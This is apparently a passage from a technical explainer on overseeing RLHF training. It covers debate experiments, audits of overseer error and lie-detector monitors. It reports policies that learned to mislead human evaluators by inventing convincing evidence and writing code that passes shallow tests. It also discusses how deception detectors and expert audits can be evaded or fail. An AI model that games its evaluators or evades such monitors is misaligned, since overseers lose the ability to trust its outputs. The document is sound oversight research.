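The contrast is less clear than the title suggests. Most of the stronger model judges started at about 85% or above, so they had less room to improve. The researchers also instructed some models to hold false beliefs, and a model that sticks to such a belief may just be following its instructions. The people in the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so their accuracy would probably have risen somewhat even if they had all guessed again. After the debate, they were 9 points more accurate than the consultancy group. If the groups had 92 and 80 people, as the percentages suggest, the 95% interval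 for that difference runs from about −6 to 24 points.

An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025), found a smaller contrast between people and models. On claims about COVID-19 and climate change, people were right 70.1% of the time, ordinary model judges 69.8%, and models told to act as particular kinds of people 78.5%. Debate improved human accuracy by 4% to 10% compared with consultancy, and helped people who started with mainstream beliefs more than it helped sceptics.

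Model judges also have at least one bias that people lack. According to *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, they give higher scores to models that tend to make the same mistakes they do. A method that works with a model judge therefore still needs to be tested with the kind of people who will use it.

Carro and colleagues' results also suggest how to combine several people's judgments. The accuracy of a vote weighted by confidence rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy, which stayed at about 62% to 63%. Judges were right 61% of the time overall, but 75% when they put their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. A developer could have several aides score a bill separately, and ask an expert about the bills on which they feel unsure.

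### Approval without correctness

The people in these studies judged outputs from policies that had not been trained to win their approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied policies that had. One policy, built on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. A second policy of about the same size wrote programs.

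People then checked outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes for each answer and could consult the story. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests on it.

| Task | Source of the training reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Wrong outputs that people approved |
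|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Model trained on people's ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories | Model trained on general chat preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | The two easiest test cases | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct than before. The story policy learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue consistently for wrong answers. The programming policy wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests that people tended to try. People spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless.

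In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the story policy in this study had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though researchers often cite the study as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. The training code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model did not see the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, about 98% of the policy's answers were the same letter.

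Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full text, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the hacking did not return. The missing text therefore explains why the policy failed to learn, but does not fully explain the original result. They repeated only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. The programming experiment had a milder version of the same problem, with about 30% of the problem descriptions cut off.

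The original study's first author told them that the story had been left out deliberately, because human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. Even so, the figures probably overstate what happens when the reward depends at least partly on correctness. They are better evidence about an overseer who cannot check the work. An aide who never reads the schedules would reward a policy for sounding right about them, and other hurried readers might then believe it too.

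### Too much reliance and too little

A critique can help people catch such errors only if they give it the right amount of weight. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied this by having people mark 1,918 sentences from a Gemini model's responses as accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was correct on 87.7% of the sentences, and a majority vote of several people was correct on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, people were correct on 71.3% and the fact-checker on 60.5%.

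The researchers then showed people different parts of the fact-checker's work on these difficult sentences. People rely on the fact-checker too much if, when it is wrong, they do worse with its help than without it. They rely on it too little if they still give the wrong verdict when it is right.

Without help, people correctly judged 71.3% of the sentences that the fact-checker had got right and 61.5% of those it had got wrong. Showing them its reasoning and verdict raised the first figure to 86% but significantly lowered the second. Showing them only search results and quotations from web pages raised the first figure to 79.3% without lowering the second, which was 64.0%, and was the only form of help that clearly improved overall accuracy. Showing them two opposing reports, as in a one-turn debate, changed neither figure significantly, and Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have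 ignored the reports.

Model judges can also trust critiques without checking them, so the lesson may apply to them as well as to human overseers. If a critic quotes clause 40 of the housing bill, the aide can check the quotation, but if it adds "this bill is unacceptable, confidence 90%", she also has a reason to skip the check. The experiment tested fact-checking reports, though, and a subtle flaw may need an explanation as well as a quotation.

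The best form of help also changed as people gained experience. In a later round with the same pool of people, unaided individual accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped, and showing the full report with its verdict and confidence made people less accurate. So a developer would need to repeat this comparison as overseers gain practice.

### An audit of 200 outputs

When true scores are expensive, a developer can collect them for a small sample of outputs. Suppose the developer draws 200 outputs at random from the current policy, and the overseer accepts 180. Experts then check all 200 without seeing the overseer's verdicts and find that 140 are correct.

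| | Right, according to experts | Wrong, according to experts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer accepts | 134 | 46 | 180 |
| Overseer rejects | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The average overseer score is 90% and the average true score is 70%, so the gap is 20 points. To see how precise this estimate is, let $d$ be the overseer's verdict minus the experts' verdict on the same output, counting acceptance as 1 and rejection as 0. Then $d$ is 1 for the 46 false acceptances, −1 for the 6 false rejections and 0 for the other 148 outputs. The estimated gap is the average of $d$:

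$$\hat{G} = \frac{46 - 6}{200} = 0.20.$$

The variance of $d$ is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Since $d^2$ is 1 whenever the verdicts differ,

$$s^2 = \frac{46 + 6}{200} - 0.20^2 = 0.22.$$

The standard error is $\sqrt{0.22/200} \approx 0.033$, and the 95% interval is $0.20 \pm 1.96 \times 0.033$, or about 13.5 to 26.5 points.

This calculation is called paired because it compares two verdicts on the same output. Treating the 90% and the 70% as if they came from separate samples would give a wider interval, from about 12.4 to 27.6 points. For scores out of 10, $d$ is the difference between the two scores, and the developer calculates its average and variance the same way.

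The table also shows that the gap arises because the overseer accepts 77% of the wrong outputs and rejects only 4% of the right ones. On average, a right output still earns 0.19 more reward than a wrong one, so the reward favours right outputs, but only weakly.

An audit of this size can detect a large gap but not a small change in the gap. If a second audit of 200 outputs has a similar variance, the margin of error for the change in the gap is about 9 points, so a rise from 20 to 25 points could easily be chance. Halving that margin would take four times as many outputs in each audit.

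### Keeping the audit honest

The outputs have to come from the current policy, because training changes which mistakes the policy makes. In Wang's experiment, an audit from the start of training would have badly underestimated how many wrong answers the judges later accepted. The sample also has to be random. Checking the highest-scoring outputs is a good way to find exploits, but the developer should keep those results out of the average.

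The experts' verdicts must also stay out of the reward. Otherwise, the policy can learn to exploit the experts' errors, and the audit is no longer an independent check. Using the audit to choose a checkpoint (a saved version of the policy) creates a milder form of this problem. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true gap of 20 points, and the developer audits 200 outputs from each. The lowest of the ten estimates will average about 15 points, purely by chance. The developer therefore needs a fresh audit of the chosen checkpoint before trusting its result.

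Experts make mistakes too. Let $q$ be the share of outputs that they call right, $a_e$ the share of wrong outputs that they pass, and $b_e$ the share of right outputs that they fail. The share that is really right is then

$$p = \frac{q - a_e}{1 - a_e - b_e}.$$

In the example, $q$ is 0.70. If the experts pass 15% of wrong outputs and fail 5% of right ones, $p$ is 0.69 and the gap is about 21 points instead of 20. If they pass 30% of wrong outputs and never fail a right one, $p$ is 0.57 and the gap is 33 points. This correction works even if the experts and the overseer tend to make the same mistakes, because the gap depends only on the two averages. The counts of false acceptances and false rejections are harder to correct, since they depend on which outputs the experts got wrong.

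The developer can estimate $a_e$ by mixing outputs with planted flaws into the audit. But a trained policy's real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones, as Wen and colleagues' results suggest, so the estimate is probably too low. A second group of experts with more time can recheck some of the outputs the first group passed. If both groups have the same blind spot, neither check will reveal it.

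### When the gap grows

If a second audit shows a clearly larger gap, the developer should first check the share of outputs that experts call right. If that share has fallen, training is making the policy worse, and the developer should stop and return to an earlier checkpoint. If the share is still rising, training may still be worthwhile, but the overseer score is no longer a good guide to quality. Stopping has the strongest evidence of the available responses, because true scores rose and then fell in many experiments. A KL budget can set a stopping point in advance. But neither stopping nor a KL budget improves the overseer, so the problem is likely to return if training resumes.

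Another response is to retrain the overseer on the errors the audit found, then test it on a fresh sample. There is less evidence for this, because Gao and colleagues only estimated the benefit. Their overseers also needed roughly 2,000 comparisons to do much better than chance, so an audit's 200 verdicts could at most adjust an overseer that already works.

The developer can also send doubtful outputs to better evaluators. Jain and colleagues sent people the 15% of sentences on which their fact-checker was least confident. Accuracy on the full set rose from 87.7% to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when people also saw the search results and quotations. Practice may explain some of that last gain, because the people who saw the quotations worked in a later round. In a still later round, people without any help brought accuracy to 90.3%.

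This method misses errors that the overseer confidently accepts, because nobody sends those to an expert. Training could make such errors more common, since they earn the highest rewards. Also sending experts a random sample of the confident verdicts would show whether this is happening.

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, used a lie detector as a different warning sign. The detector is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text, and estimates whether a response is deceptive. During labelling, suspicious responses go to an expensive, trusted labeller, and the rest go to a cheap one that deceptive responses can fool. The resulting preferences train a reward model, which then trains the policy. The detector is not used while the policy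 trains, so the policy has less opportunity to learn to evade it.

With the detector set to catch 99% of deceptive responses, the rate of undetected deception fell from 34% for a model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. This is encouraging, because one might expect a larger policy to exploit the cheap labeller more effectively, but 14% is still high.

The method also depends on training the detector on data that matches the task. For a Qwen model, a detector set to catch 90% of deceptive responses wrongly flagged 1.9% of honest ones when its training data matched the task, and as many as 67% when the data came from another dataset. If 1,000 of 10,000 responses were deceptive, the matched detector would send about 1,070 responses to the trusted labeller. The mismatched one would send about 6,930, which would remove most of the reduction in labelling work. Hollinsworth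 and colleagues also tried rejecting every flagged response, with no trusted labeller. This worked about as well when false alarms were rare, but with the mismatched detector it would punish most honest responses.

Their test was somewhat artificial because each lie was obvious from the conversation, so a monitor that only read the text would have done better than the detector. A lie detector also offers little protection against honest mistakes. If the policy accidentally leaves a loophole in clause 40 of its bill, its activations may show no sign of deception.

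The last option is to keep the overseer's scores but interpret them differently. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling what evaluators believe the AI did, so that a developer can infer their values even from mistaken feedback. Suppose the aide would give a sound bill a score of $y$ and a bill with a loophole a score of $x$, but she cannot tell for certain which kind she is reading. She thinks one bill has a 50% chance of containing a loophole and gives it 5. She thinks another has a 10% chance and gives it 7.4. If each score is the average she expects, then

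$$0.5x + 0.5y = 5, \qquad 0.1x + 0.9y = 7.4,$$

which gives $x = 2$ and $y = 8$. If the developer later learns that the second bill does contain a loophole, its reward should be 2 instead of 7.4.

If she had thought the same chance applied to both bills, the two scores would have given only one equation, which many pairs of values would have fitted. Lang and Forré analyse when this ambiguity remains. The answer can also depend heavily on the beliefs the developer assumes. If the developer assumes that the aide put the first chance at 30% instead of 50%, the same scores imply that $x$ is −3.4.

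Lang and Forré therefore look for ways to rely less on an exact model of the evaluator's beliefs. They suggest adapting a large AI model so that its internal representations mimic those beliefs, but call this proposal preliminary. Support for the approach is mostly theoretical, and in their earlier simulations, Lang and colleagues assumed that the developer knows the evaluator's beliefs exactly. If the developer already knows about the loophole, it is simpler to show it to the aide and ask her for a new score, which does not require guessing what she believed.
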